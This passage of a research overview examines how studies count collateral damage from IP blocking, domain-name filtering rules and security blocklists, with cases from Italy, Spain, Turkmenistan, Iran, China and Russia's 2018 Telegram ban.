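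Some of the 510 innocent sites affected were still reachable. The blocklist included at least one web address belonging to 426 of them. For another 72, it covered only a mail server, so the site would still load in Italy but its email might fail. Ten had a blocked name server and at least one that still worked. The other two each depended on another domain name that Piracy Shield had blocked.

The damage was again concentrated in a small share of addresses. About 1% of those still blocked, 131 addresses, accounted for 508 of the 510 affected sites, and three of these addresses affected more than 60 sites each.

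Some of these sites may have started using their addresses after the block. Hosting companies reuse addresses, and some rent them from other owners. The researchers found 453 addresses that entered the rental market only after Piracy Shield had blocked them, and 451 of those were still blocked. The number of innocent sites affected by a blocklist can therefore grow even if nobody adds an address to it.

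In February 2024, for example, Piracy Shield blocked an address belonging to Hetzner, a large German hosting company. A Portuguese hosting provider later rented the address without knowing about the block, and noticed only when it lost email contact with Italian customers. The block disrupted 325 domains for 16 days in May 2024. The provider confirmed what had happened when the researchers contacted it, which is valuable because the study otherwise inferred harm from DNS records.

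The team also looked for past damage and found another 7,742 affected names. Of these, 2,220 still answered web requests. The paper reports 665 as innocent, 411 as streaming and 1,114 as unclear, which leaves 30 unaccounted for. The team classified the sites by their content in 2025, but some may have had different content when the block affected them.

This historical count covers only blocks that were still in force in June 2025, because Infotech does not give the dates on which blocks ended. It therefore leaves out short blocks, even those that affected many sites. In February 2024 Piracy Shield blocked a Cloudflare address and made more than 40,000 websites unreachable, yet the study's present and past totals add up to fewer than 15,000 names. Leaving out short blocks probably also raises the study's average for how long a domain was affected, which is about 320 days.

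### Iraq: tests against an official list

In *Internet Censorship in Iraq and Its Impact on Useful Content*, Al-Dujaily describes 2025 tests of 50,000 popular domains and more than 100,000 from a private list obtained from Iraq's Ministry of Communications. The team ran the tests from three fixed-line home networks and one mobile network.

The ministry's list gives some evidence of what the government meant to block. If a popular domain isn't on the list but fails because its address is blocked, it is a good candidate for overblocking. This isn't certain, because individual providers seemed to add their own rules, and one of them could have blocked the domain deliberately.

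Al-Dujaily reports that IP blocking affected business, information technology and education sites, but does not say how many domains were blocked. The categories help show what kinds of service were at risk, but they can't establish that a site was blocked by accident, since a government may block an educational site deliberately.

The study also found that IP blocking varied much more across the four networks than DNS blocking, which was fairly consistent. Many Iraqi providers bypass the ministry's central filtering point, and the Kurdistan region follows its own policy. A count of the domains behind one provider's blocked addresses would therefore be a weak basis for a national estimate.

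### Errors that make the count too low

To count the domains behind a blocked address, researchers must first know that it is blocked. OONI's count of 4 to 20 blocked addresses per hour includes only those that volunteers happened to test. Coinerella's blog article *First, You Got To Get Mad* cites a measurement inside Digi's network that found nearly 800 blocked addresses during a single match, and a statement by LALIGA's president that the number is up to 3,000.

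The number of missing domains depends on which addresses are missing, as well as how many. Hundreds of untested Amazon addresses might add only a few thousand domains, while one crowded Cloudflare address could add hundreds of thousands. The choice of test sites also matters. OONI's *Bloqueos LaLiga* (2025), a list that volunteers can load into the testing app, consists of domains affected by earlier blocks, popular services in Spain and pages related to the league, so it is better for tracking known blocks than for finding new ones.

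Domains missing from the scan also cause undercounting, possibly on a much larger scale. OONI's list had 18,592 names behind the one blocked Squarespace address. If that was the company's busiest address, where Habib and colleagues found about 9.8 million live domains, the list included about 0.2% of them. A Cloudflare executive told TechRadar (*La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain*) that some addresses may have hundreds of thousands or even millions of domains behind them. Cloudflare has an interest in emphasising the damage, but Habib and colleagues' DNS data support the claim that such addresses exist.

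A count of domains can also miss services that depend on a blocked one. The domains OONI listed as affected include s3.amazonaws.com, which Amazon's customers use to store and deliver files, and registry.terraform.io, where programmers download software components. Each counts as one domain, but a failure at either could disrupt many other sites and systems. The Twente team warned that it had probably also missed failures in databases and other services that connect directly to an address.

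### Errors that make the count too high

The most obvious way to overcount collateral damage is to include the blocks' intended targets. OONI's 554,507 domains include the pirate streaming sites the blocks were aimed at, eight of which OONI names as examples, but The Next Web (2026) reported that the blocks had hit more than 500,000 legitimate domains. Targets may be a small fraction of the total, but OONI does not report how many there are.

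Many of the other domains may not be working websites. In the Italian study, 73% of the affected names did not answer a web request, and many of those that did were parked or otherwise impossible to classify. OONI did not report a similar check. The 73% figure cannot be applied directly to Spain because OONI's list has a larger share of popular sites, which are more likely to be active.

A count of names can also include the same organisation more than once. It may include a site's main address, its "www" address and several subdomains, even if they all lead to the same service. The 7,114 names in the Italian study belonged to 5,228 registered domains.

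Old DNS scans can make the count too high or too low. A May scan used for a January block would wrongly include a site that moved to the blocked address in April, and would miss one that left between the block and the scan. Owners have good reason to leave a blocked address. One Saturday night, a block hit the support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's consumer brand. By Sunday the forum had moved from Cloudflare to Amazon, as Van der Sar reported in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*. A scan from the following week would have shown the forum at an address that was not blocked on that Saturday.

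OONI's use of one scan for all blocks before May 4 may also make the hourly counts look steadier than they were. If providers blocked the same addresses in January and April, the method would give the same number of domains for both months, however many had moved in between. This matters less for the overall finding, because Vodafone's ONO network had hours with more than 400,000 affected domains in mid-May, when OONI was scanning four times a day.

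A domain may also be reachable through an address that the researchers did not consider. This is clearest for partially blocked domains, which OONI includes in its hourly totals, but it can also happen with domains that appear fully blocked. The Twente team called a domain completely affected if Piracy Shield blocked all its IPv4 addresses. The team found no IPv6 addresses on the blocklist, so some of those sites may have stayed reachable over IPv6.

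OONI describes its result as a lower bound. That is probably right for the number of domain names behind blocked addresses, since its list covers only a small part of the internet. It is less certain for the number of innocent, working websites that people in Spain could not reach, because OONI did not remove targets or inactive domains. Since OONI published the full list, researchers could estimate this error by checking a random sample. A sample of 1,000 domains would give the share of innocent, working sites to within about three percentage points, apart from any cases they could not classify.

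## Counting the sites caught by a name-filtering rule

A filter that reads domain names can spare the other sites at a shared IP address, but it can still overblock. Censors often write a rule as a pattern, which may match names they didn't intend to block. Wendzel and colleagues list imperfect patterns among the causes of overblocking.

Suppose a censor wants to block news.example and its subdomains, such as www.news.example. The result depends on how the censor writes the rule:

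| Domain name | Rule: contains "news.example" | Rule: is "news.example" or ends in ".news.example" | Rule: ends in ".example" |
|---|---|---|---|
| news.example (target) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| www.news.example (target) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| goodnews.example | Blocked | Open | Blocked |
| news.example.org | Blocked | Open | Open |

The substring rule catches two sites by accident. The rule on ".example" catches only one of them, but it also blocks every other site in that top-level domain. Even the more precise rule in the middle can overblock if news.example is a platform that gives each customer a subdomain.

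### Inferring the rule from outside

Censors rarely publish their patterns, so researchers work them out from the filter's reactions. The national filters of China, Iran and Turkmenistan react to traffic both entering and leaving the country. A researcher abroad can therefore send a DNS query to an address inside the country where no machine answers DNS queries, and any answer must be a forgery from the filter. Researchers can test hundreds of millions of names this way, while Censored Planet's DNS test can try only a few thousand because it relies on other people's resolvers.

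The method has four steps:

1. Send a long list of names through the filter, several times each, and record which ones draw a forged reply.
2. Take each blocked name and attach random text before it, after it or on both sides, with and without a dot.
3. Find the shortest string that still triggers the filter.
4. Run the inferred patterns over a list of registered domains and count the unrelated names that match.

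China's filter, for example, once blocked mentorproject.org. Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2021) traced this to a rule for torproject.org, the site of the Tor anonymity network, in *How Great is the Great Firewall?*. If a query for a random name such as xyz.torproject.org gets a forged reply and a query for xyztorproject.org does not, the rule covers only the site and its subdomains. If both get forged replies, the rule lacks a dot before "torproject.org" and matches any name with that ending.

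Web filters are harder to test because they normally act only after two machines have opened a connection. But the filters in China, Iran and Turkmenistan still work when packets are missing, probably because traffic can take different routes in each direction. In China and Iran, researchers could send an opening packet followed by a web request, as if the other machine had replied. In Turkmenistan, they had to send the request twice, 5 to 29 seconds apart.

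The first step records what the filter did. The last step is a prediction about names that may never have been sent, and it would be wrong for any site the censor had exempted from the rule.

### Turkmenistan: a few very broad patterns

Turkmenistan has about six million people, of whom 38% were online, and only 22,700 IPv4 addresses, so volunteers and public servers are scarce. In *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship*, Nourin, Tran and colleagues (2023) tested the country's filter entirely from abroad. After a day, the filter stopped reacting to their machine, and it still did not react more than half a year later, so the team switched to rented servers and changed the servers' addresses often.

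The team also had to find out which addresses the filter covered, because a test aimed at an unfiltered address would have made every name look unblocked. About a third of the country's addresses triggered the filter, and neighbouring addresses could behave differently.

In September 2022 the researchers sent 15.5 million domain names and found more than 122,000 censored. The filter for unencrypted web traffic (HTTP) blocked about 105,700 of them, the HTTPS filter 28,600 and the DNS filter 17,500. The researchers inferred 16,500 rules from these names, and about 6,000 of the rules were broad enough to catch unrelated sites. They then checked the rules against 718 million names from domain registries and a public web crawl, and found more than 5.4 million unrelated names that would match.

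Some of the broadest rules were very short:

| Pattern anywhere in the name | Filter | Names matched | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| .cyou | DNS, HTTPS | 887,000 | The whole .cyou top-level domain |
| vpn | HTTP | 568,000 | nordvpn.com, openvpn.net |
| porn | DNS | 480,000 | pornhub.com, antipornography.org |
| wn.com | HTTP | 300,000 | dawn.com, bandsintown.com |
| w.org | HTTP | 217,000 | hrw.org, tensorflow.org |
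| twitter.com | DNS, HTTP, HTTPS | 175,000 | johnnys-twitter.com |

The ten worst rules together matched about 3.5 million names. If few names match more than one of them, these ten rules out of 6,000 account for nearly two thirds of the estimated damage. The total is therefore sensitive to mistakes about a few rules.

Six of those ten rules, with about 1.7 million matches, applied only to HTTP. Browsers increasingly go straight to the encrypted version of a site by default, which would not trigger these rules, so a visitor could still load the page unless another rule also matched the name. The 5.4 million figure is the number of names that match at least one filter's rules, which is larger than the number of sites a current browser would fail to reach.

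A rule can also do notable harm when it matches few names. The DNS filter blocked every name beginning with "doh.", probably to stop DNS over HTTPS (DoH) services, which encrypt DNS lookups. This also blocked the websites of health departments in Pennsylvania, Washington state, the Philippines and elsewhere, whose addresses begin the same way.

### Iran: whole families of names

Iran's blocklist was far larger. Tai, Sengottuvelavan and colleagues (2025) scanned all 11 million of the country's IPv4 addresses for *IRBlock* between November 2024 and January 2025, and found DNS and HTTP filtering at 6.8 million of them. They then sent more than 700 million names towards filtered addresses where no machine seemed to be active. To exclude brief faults, they counted a name as censored only if the filter blocked it on at least three separate days.

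More than 6 million names, belonging to 3.3 million registered domains, passed that test. OONI's volunteers tested about 2,700 domains in Iran over the same period. A list that short can show that a particular site is blocked, but not how many sites a pattern catches.

Just over half of the registered domains, 1.7 million, fell under rules that blocked every domain with a certain ending. These endings included .il (Israel), .com.mx (commercial sites in Mexico) and .my.id (Indonesia).

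The results are weaker evidence of which sites any one Iranian could open. Tai and colleagues did not test HTTPS filtering at scale, because that would have required using other people's servers in Iran. Two large networks, MCCI and IranCell, together have 3.6 million addresses, and under 1% of those showed any filtering. The networks may be exempt, as the researchers suggest, but a filter that acts only on connections opened from inside them would look the same from abroad.

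The count also describes a system that has since changed. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how the authorities let only selected protocols through the national gateway in June 2025, and international traffic fell by about 90%. On January 8, 2026, they cut almost all traffic. During a shutdown, a list of blocked names is of very little use for measuring overblocking, because nearly every foreign site is unreachable.

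### China: a missing dot, later added

The most careful count comes from China, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Hoang, Niaki and colleagues built a system called GFWatch, which tested 534 million names between April and December 2020. It sent DNS queries from the United States to two machines in China that the team controlled, neither of which ran a DNS service. It tested each name at least three times a day, then retested the blocked ones from inside China.

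GFWatch found 311,000 censored names. The team classed 270,000 as intended targets and 41,000, or about 13%, as innocuous. That is 0.15 innocuous names for each intended target. (One sentence in the paper gives the total as 331,000, apparently by mistake.) Unlike the 5.4 million names in Turkmenistan, all 41,000 had actually triggered the filter.

Here too, a few rules caused most of the overblocking. The ten worst accounted for more than 24,000 of the 41,000 unrelated names blocked. A rule for 919.com blocked 11,227 unrelated names with the same ending. One for jetos.com blocked Portuguese-language sites whose names end in "projetos" ("projects"), and one for sscenter.net blocked dentalwellnesscenter.net.

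The researchers also tested whether the overblocking could come from an approximate lookup, which some filters use to save time and which occasionally reports a match where there is none. They sent 200 million random names that did not exist, and the filter blocked none, so the true error rate is very unlikely to exceed 1.5 in 100 million. At that rate, lookup errors would account for about eight of the names in the study, so the patterns themselves must be causing the overblocking.

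China has since repaired most of these rules, so the 41,000 figure is out of date. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) tested 1.02 billion names over 20 months to September 2023 and found that nine of the ten worst DNS rules now began with a dot, which limits them to the site and its subdomains. A few overbroad rules remained in the HTTP filter, including one for archive.today.

Overblocking then reappeared at the provincial level. In 2023, people in Henan began reporting that they could not open sites that worked elsewhere in China. For *A Wall Behind A Wall* (2025), Wu, Zohaib and colleagues rented servers in the province and found a second filter that blocked a cumulative 4.2 million domains between November 2023 and March 2025. The national filter blocked 741,542, according to Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025).

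Much of the difference came from Henan repeatedly imposing and lifting rules that blocked generic endings such as .com.au and .org.uk. A cumulative total is a poor measure of such rules because blocking .com.au for a week would permanently add every .com.au site on the test list. Similarly, one blocked hour was enough to add a domain to OONI's Spanish total.

No test from abroad could have found the Henan filter, since it acts only on traffic leaving the province. Such tests also miss some of what the national filter blocks. Of 10,000 popular domains, Wu and colleagues found 68 that it blocked only when the connection began inside China.

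### Guessing what the censor meant

Anyone with a suitable server could have sent the 311,000 names again in 2020 to check whether China's filter reacted, but only the censors can directly check which names they meant to block. The researchers had no list of targets, so they inferred intent from spelling. Hoang, Niaki and colleagues called a name innocuous if it contained a shorter blocked name without being a subdomain of it. Nourin and colleagues asked whether the registered domain was related to the pattern.

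Deliberate blocking can look accidental when a rule matches sites by spelling. Turkmenistan's "vpn" rule matches nordvpn.com, which sells virtual private networks, a common way around censorship. Using one there can bring seven years in prison, so that match is almost certainly deliberate. The "vpn" and "porn" rules have about a million matches between them, close to a fifth of the 5.4 million. The censor probably meant to block many of those sites, though presumably not antipornography.org.

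It is harder to tell whether hrw.org, the site of Human Rights Watch, was blocked by accident. The name matches the rule for w.org, a domain used by the blogging software WordPress, so the blocking looks accidental. But a government that jails people for using VPNs might well have blocked a human rights group on purpose. Once a broad rule covers a name, a separate rule for that name makes no visible difference, so the method cannot detect it.

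Given the hostility between Iran and Israel, Iran's rule on .il looks more like a policy against everything Israeli than a mistake, although Tai and colleagues describe the sites it catches as inadvertently overblocked. If so, Iran meant to block even harmless sites, such as that of a bakery in Haifa. The rule on .com.mx has no such obvious motive. The number of harmless sites blocked can therefore differ widely from the number blocked unintentionally, but studies of name filtering tend to treat the two as the same.

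The test can also undercount innocent names, so the figure of 41,000 may well be too low. In August 2020 GFWatch added more than 30,000 subdomains of platforms that China already blocked, such as appspot.com, where Google's customers run their own applications. The test classed them all as intended because they were true subdomains. It did the same with the computer science department at the University of Colorado, whose blocked domain includes a site for course materials. Hoang, Niaki and colleagues cite that case as overblocking, but it falls outside their own definition.

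The censor's later changes offer some evidence of intent. In 2021 the researchers could not say whether the damage was deliberate, but noted that it had lasted long enough for the operators to have known about it. The dots China added afterwards suggest that it had not wanted those matches, even if it had tolerated them. An official list, like the one researchers obtained in Iraq, would be better evidence.

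### Matches that nobody would have visited

These counts include many names that have no website. Only 25,600 of the 41,000 innocuous names caught by China's filter had any DNS record, so the other 37.5% would not have loaded anywhere. Some of the 25,600 may be parked.

A working site may still have no audience in the censored country. Turkmenistan had roughly 2.3 million internet users at the time of the study, fewer than half the number of unrelated names that matched its rules. People there probably never tried to open most of the 770,000 domains registered under .cyou.

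Global popularity rankings are a poor guide to which blocked sites people in the censored country would visit. A Brazilian engineering firm's site with "projetos" in its name may have many visitors in Brazil but none in China. Nourin and colleagues decided against ranking the blocked sites by popularity, because a useful ranking would have to reflect who visits a site, when and from where. Logs from resolvers inside the country would show which names people had tried to look up, but the providers that hold them answer to the censor.

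For some names, the people cut off were outside the country. About 5,100 of China's innocuous names relied entirely on name servers inside China. Lookups from inside China could reach those servers without crossing the national filter, but every lookup from abroad had to pass through it and could return a forged address. A count based on visitors in China would have missed most of that harm.

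## Measuring wrongful blocking by security blocklists

A security blocklist contains IP addresses or domain names that its curators link to spam, malware or attacks. Many of these lists are free for anyone to download, so researchers seldom have to infer their contents the way they must infer a censor's rules. It is harder to tell whether an entry belongs on the list and who else depends on the listed address or name.

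### How an entry becomes a block

Curators usually list an address after someone sees it sending spam, guessing passwords, scanning for weak machines or taking part in an attack. Some also merge other people's lists. FireHOL, an open-source firewall project, combines outside sources into four lists. Level 1 is meant to have as few errors as possible, while level 4 covers more kinds of attack and may include many false positives.

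A mail server can refuse messages from an address on a blocklist, and a website can turn away visitors from that address or make them solve a puzzle first. A resolver can withhold the answer to a query for a listed name. Blackholing instead blocks traffic to the victim's address. When attackers flood a machine with traffic, its network can ask other networks to discard everything sent to that machine, which protects the links the machine shares with others.

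For *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) surveyed 65 network operators recruited through mailing lists. Of these, 85% used outside blocklists, on average two paid and ten public ones. Most (59%) used lists to block addresses directly, and 35% fed them into systems that also weigh other evidence. Because operators use the same lists, one mistaken entry can cut a person off from many unrelated services.

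### Innocent sites at a listed address

The best-known estimate of the harm to websites is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade*, Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2020) matched FireHOL's four lists and a fifth list of advertising and tracking addresses, all from July 2019, with three collections of DNS records. They built one collection themselves from daily lookups of 8.6 million names in nine countries. The other two were public and covered 242 million and 2 billion names.

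Almost half of the matched addresses hosted a single domain, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. Hoang and colleagues concluded that good modern blocklists cause minimal collateral damage.

Listed addresses with websites were more likely than other addresses to be shared, so the data don't support such a reassuring conclusion. Of all IPv4 addresses in the researchers' own collection, 70.5% hosted a single domain, compared with 61% and 93% in the two public collections.

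Counting addresses also doesn't show how unevenly domains are spread across them. If 50 of 100 listed addresses hosted one domain each, 41 hosted ten and 9 hosted 5,000, the counts would fit the published result, but just nine addresses would host 99% of the 45,460 domains.

The researchers also did not check which sites were harmful. The number of domains at an address doesn't show this, since a lone domain may belong to an innocent shop with a hacked server, and a hundred domains at one address may all be phishing sites.

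Most listed addresses had no known website. Level 1 covered 625 million addresses, about 15% of all possible IPv4 addresses, but even the largest DNS collection included only 145,540 of them. Much of the rest was probably reserved or unallocated space, which some of FireHOL's sources track. Blocking that space harms almost nobody, so including it in an error rate would be misleading.

### Protective DNS and lists that disagree

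Schools, companies and public bodies increasingly use protective DNS, which is meant to block dangerous domain names. In *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025) tested what three free blocklists would have blocked on a research and education network serving hundreds of institutions. One list covered phishing and scams, another malware, and the third threats in general.

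The researchers blocked nothing. They recorded the answers that the network's resolvers gave to a subset of users from June 19 to 25, 2025, a total of more than 890 million packets, and looked for listed names. The packets contained 1.79 million different names:

| List | Names that users looked up | Also on another of the three lists |
|---|---|---|
| OTX (phishing and scams) | 27 | 3 |
| HaGeZi Threat Intelligence Feeds | 2,907 | 30 |
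| Toulouse Malware | 236 | 27 |

Together the lists would have blocked 3,140 names, or 0.18% of those looked up. About 99% of these names were on only one list, so which of them a user can reach depends heavily on which list the network chooses.

This disagreement does not measure error, because a phishing list and a malware list have different aims and neither is complete. In at least one case, though, curators directly contradicted each other when one kept blocking a frequently used domain that another deliberately left open.

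Plonka and colleagues did not judge which of the 3,140 names were harmless. That would have been difficult, because the lists rarely record why a name was added. The study also counted names instead of lookups or users.

Address lists also disagree, and they miss many real threats. *BotScan* (2026) compared three threat-intelligence services on 382 live addresses that its own scans had identified as part of the control systems of botnets (networks of hijacked devices). VirusTotal missed 82, URLhaus missed 115, and IBM X-Force rated 302 as benign. VirusTotal counted an address as malicious if any of its contributing vendors flagged it.

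A curator can reduce such misses by accepting weaker evidence, but will then list more innocent addresses. Just over half of the 382 addresses belonged to peer-to-peer botnets, in which hijacked devices pass commands to one another. Some of those devices are probably in people's homes, where blocking the address also cuts off the owner and anyone who shares the connection.

### Users who share or inherit a listed address

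Blocklisting an IP address can harm people who share it at the time and people who use it later. If a provider reassigns addresses among its subscribers, a subscriber can inherit the bad reputation of whoever had the address the day before.

Ramanathan and colleagues looked for both kinds of reuse. To find simultaneous sharing, they crawled BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs pass on one another's addresses and port numbers. When the crawler found several ports listed for one address, it sent a message to each. If two ports replied with different identifiers, at least two BitTorrent programs were active behind that address. If only one replied, the other port numbers were probably out of date.

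To find addresses that are reassigned from one user to another, the researchers used 16 months of connection logs from 15,703 RIPE Atlas measurement devices. They selected 629 devices that had stayed within one autonomous system (AS), used at least eight addresses and changed address about once a day. They then treated the whole block of 256 addresses around each address these devices had used as being reassigned daily.

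The team checked 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020. Of the 2.2 million addresses listed, it identified 29,700 as shared and 22,700 as reassigned between users, a little over 1% each. About 60% of the lists included at least one shared address, and 53% included at least one reassigned address.

The crawler found only two active users at 68.5% of the shared addresses, and the most it found at any address was 78. These counts are minimums, because the crawler could count only people who were using BitTorrent at the time. Two BitTorrent programs may also be running on two computers in the same home, so the method can show that an address is shared but not whether one household or several share it.

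Reassigned addresses stayed on a blocklist for an average of three days. If an address passes to a new subscriber each day, about two innocent people inherit the listing in that time. Shared addresses stayed listed for an average of ten days. The longest listing lasted 44 days, the full length of the second measurement period, so it may have lasted longer.

Many operators know about the problem. Of the 34 who answered a question about it, 56% blamed address sharing for errors in blocklists and 76% blamed changing addresses. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) describes these percentages as shares of all 65 operators, but the other 31 did not answer the question.

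Cloudflare can observe far more users because it handles visits to its customers' websites. To find addresses behind carrier-grade NAT, Giotsas and Fayed first collected known examples. They traced routes from more than 9,000 RIPE Atlas devices to the devices' own public addresses. If a route passed through a range reserved for carrier-grade NAT, the device was probably behind such a NAT. They also searched address registrations and DNS records for terms such as "cgnat", and checked the results against customer and market reports.

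*An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing* (Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 215,770 carrier-grade NAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 addresses that were not shared on a large scale. The team trained a classifier to tell the three groups apart, mainly by how varied their traffic was. A scanning program may send as many requests as a thousand households, but its requests are much more alike.

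The classifier was right for 98% of the addresses in the test set. The test labels came from the same sources as the training data, so the test may not show how well the classifier works on providers that leave no such clues. Its accuracy was 96% on separate data from a proxy service and a mobile provider.

Cloudflare's customers rate-limited carrier-grade NAT addresses three times as often as other addresses, but the NAT addresses also sent 16 times as many requests, according to Giotsas and colleagues. If both ratios are per address, customers restricted the shared addresses less often per request, but someone using one was still three times as likely to have their address restricted, mostly because of other people's traffic. Cloudflare has not reported how many people the limits turned away or for how long.

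### Why a few wrong entries can do most of the harm

A blocklist can be almost entirely correct and still block many innocent people. Suppose 9,900 of its 10,000 address entries block only the subscriber responsible for the abuse. Of the 100 wrong entries, 95 each cut off one innocent household, and five each cut off 1,000 households behind carrier-grade NAT.

- Share of entries that are wrong = 100 / 10,000 = 1%
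- Innocent households blocked = 95 + (5 × 1,000) = 5,095
- Innocent share of all households blocked = 5,095 / (9,900 + 5,095) = 34%

The five shared addresses account for 98% of the harm. Correcting the other 95 mistakes would cut the error rate from 1% to about 0.05% but still leave 5,000 innocent households blocked.

Even a correct entry can cause this kind of harm. If one of the 1,000 households really is sending spam, blocking the address also cuts off the other 999. An audit that checks only whether each address sent abuse would find no error.

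Shared addresses are also more likely to end up on a list. Let *q* be the chance that a given subscriber's connection sends abuse in a week, and *n* the number of subscribers behind an address. If subscribers are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them sends abuse is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 0.1%, the results are:

| Subscribers behind the address | Chance of abuse from the address in a week |
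|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Real lists need not follow this pattern exactly, since curators may require repeated abuse or exempt addresses they know to be shared.

The newest measurements suggest that a small number of addresses carry a very large share of ordinary traffic. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly request counts from a large CDN to identify shared addresses. One household's traffic is irregular, but the combined traffic of many households follows a smooth daily cycle. The paper calls an address "massively shared" if its strongest cycle lasts 24 hours and its three strongest cycles together explain more than 70% of the variation. The researchers had to combine traffic from between 45 and 160 single-subscriber addresses to meet that standard.

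In July 2025, the 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses that met the standard sent 41.1% of IPv4 requests. On average, they each sent about 43 times as many requests as addresses that didn't meet it. Their share of traffic grew from 36% in January 2024 to 45% by October 2025. In Somalia, their share was 97%.

The number of massively shared addresses is less certain than their share of traffic. In networks that supposedly give every subscriber a separate address, the method flagged up to 2% of addresses, close to the 1.6% it flagged worldwide. Some of those may really have been shared, for example by a business or a public Wi-Fi network. False alarms among ordinary households could inflate the 1.6%, but they are very unlikely to explain the flagged addresses' 41% share of traffic.

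If blocklist operators knew which addresses were shared, they could list them separately. Ramanathan and colleagues propose such a "greylist" of reused addresses, so that a mail server, for example, could check messages from them more closely instead of refusing them all. Under their proposal, these addresses would still be blocked during a flood of attack traffic, despite the collateral damage.

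Providers can also publish the information themselves. *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths* (Gasser, May 2026) sets out a standard format for this. Each line of a provider's file lists a block of addresses and the size of the portion each customer gets. A line can also give the number of customers who share the block through NAT (IPinfo, *A New Standard for Sharing How IP Address Blocks Are Divided*).

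The format should help with IPv6 too, where a security team has to guess how large a range belongs to one customer. If the team guesses too large a range, it also blocks that customer's neighbours. Hsu and colleagues caution that it is unclear how many providers will adopt the standard.

### Traffic lost to blackholing

*Down the Black Hole* (Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues, 2019) studied blackholing at a large European internet exchange, where networks connect to pass traffic directly to one another. A member under attack announces a special route for the victim's address. The exchange's equipment then discards traffic to that address from other members that accept the route.

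The study covered 104 days from September 2018 to January 2019. The researchers recorded the blackhole announcements and a sample of one in every 10,000 packets. Members often withdraw a blackhole briefly to see whether the attack has ended, so the researchers treated announcements less than ten minutes apart as one event. This reduced 400,000 announcements to 34,000 events.

Only a third of the blackholing events came within an hour after an unusual surge in traffic. The purpose of the others is unclear. They were not necessarily mistakes, because an attack may have reached the victim by another path, and in 46% of cases the sample contained no earlier traffic to examine.

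The blackholes were also only partly effective, with members discarding an average of 50% of the packets sent to blackholed addresses. Many routers reject routes to a single address by default, and their operators had not changed the setting. The packets that still arrived included requests from legitimate visitors whose providers ignored the blackhole.

To estimate how much legitimate traffic was lost, the researchers looked for servers with a steady pattern of use. A web server, for example, receives most of its traffic on the same one or two ports every day. They found about 1,000 such servers among the blackholed addresses and counted the packets sent to each server's usual ports while a blackhole was active.

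About 300 events included such traffic, with up to a million sampled packets in a single event. At a sampling rate of one packet in 10,000, that would represent around 10 billion packets. The figure is an upper limit for these servers, since attackers may have aimed at the same ports. But it leaves out most of the blackholed addresses, because only 30% had traffic on enough days for the researchers to learn what was normal.

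Even an exact packet count would not show how much harm the blackholes did. A server under heavy attack may be unreachable to visitors even without a blackhole. People whose connections fail also tend to retry, which increases the number of lost packets but not the number of people affected.

Much of the loss seems avoidable. Most attacks came through a few well-known services that attackers misuse to amplify traffic. In 90% of events with both a surge and sampled traffic, filtering out only those services would have stopped the whole attack and let other traffic through. Members could also have limited a blackhole to the networks sending the attack, but they almost never did.

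The researchers identified about 4,000 blackholed addresses that behaved like ordinary users' connections rather than servers, and 60% of these were in consumer internet providers' networks. They suspect that disputes between online gamers prompted many of the attacks. If several subscribers share such an address through carrier-grade NAT, the blackhole cuts them all off.

Some blackholes probably outlasted the attacks by weeks. In 13% of events, the sample contained fewer than ten packets for the address, and some of those blackholes stayed active for the whole study. Nawrocki and colleagues think someone set them up by hand and forgot them. Anyone who later started using such an address would find it reachable from some networks and not others, with little to indicate why.

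## What was measured when Russia blocked Telegram

Russia's attempt to block the messaging service Telegram in April 2018 is one of the best-known cases of overblocking. Accounts usually give its scale as 16 million or 19 million IP addresses. Those totals come from a government list of addresses that the regulator told providers to block. They don't show what each provider did block or how many services failed.

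### From Telegram's own addresses to whole clouds

Russia's security service demanded that Telegram hand over the keys to users' messages, and Telegram's lawyers replied that its encryption made this impossible (Ermoshina and Musiani, *The Telegram ban*, 2021). On April 16, 2018, the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered providers to block the service. Telegram switched to addresses at cloud companies, and Roskomnadzor began blocking those companies' subnets.

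Evdokimov (2018), in *Russia vs. Telegram*, a set of technical notes for a hacker conference, gives the first day's main additions to the blocklist:

| Moscow time | Added to the list | Approximate number of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 11:39 | Telegram's own addresses | 8,000 |
| 17:58 | Amazon | 524,000 |
| 18:33 | A Telegram subnet missed in the morning | 256 |
| 20:21 | Google and more of Amazon | 1,180,000 |

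These add up to about 1.7 million, close to Evdokimov's total of 1.8 million for the day. Telegram went on working.

The number of blocked IP addresses jumped most on April 17, 2018, when it reached about 16 million. A network operator who signs as Juri (2018) reported 18.858 million on April 20 in *Russian government blocked 18mln IPs at 20/04/2018*. Evdokimov dates the peak, about 19 million, to April 22. That peak was roughly 0.4% of all IPv4 addresses.

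Juri's post names 17 of the blocked subnets, which belonged to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, DigitalOcean, OVH, Hetzner and smaller hosting companies. The smallest subnet had 512 addresses and the largest had 524,288. Together, the 17 subnets had about 1.7 million addresses, less than a tenth of the total number blocked.

Roskomnadzor had apparently planned blocking on this scale before. On March 23 the activist Mikhail Klimarev published a leaked letter about blocking 15 million IP addresses, in 36 subnets at Amazon, SoftLayer and elsewhere, to stop the walkie-talkie app Zello.

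The list then shrank to 15 million on April 28, 11 million on May 8 and 3.7 million on June 8. Evdokimov links the first cut to street protests and the second, less confidently, to a prank in which someone spelled out "digital resistance" in Morse code. He gives no reason for the third and largest cut. Russia officially lifted the ban in June 2020.

### Where the totals came from

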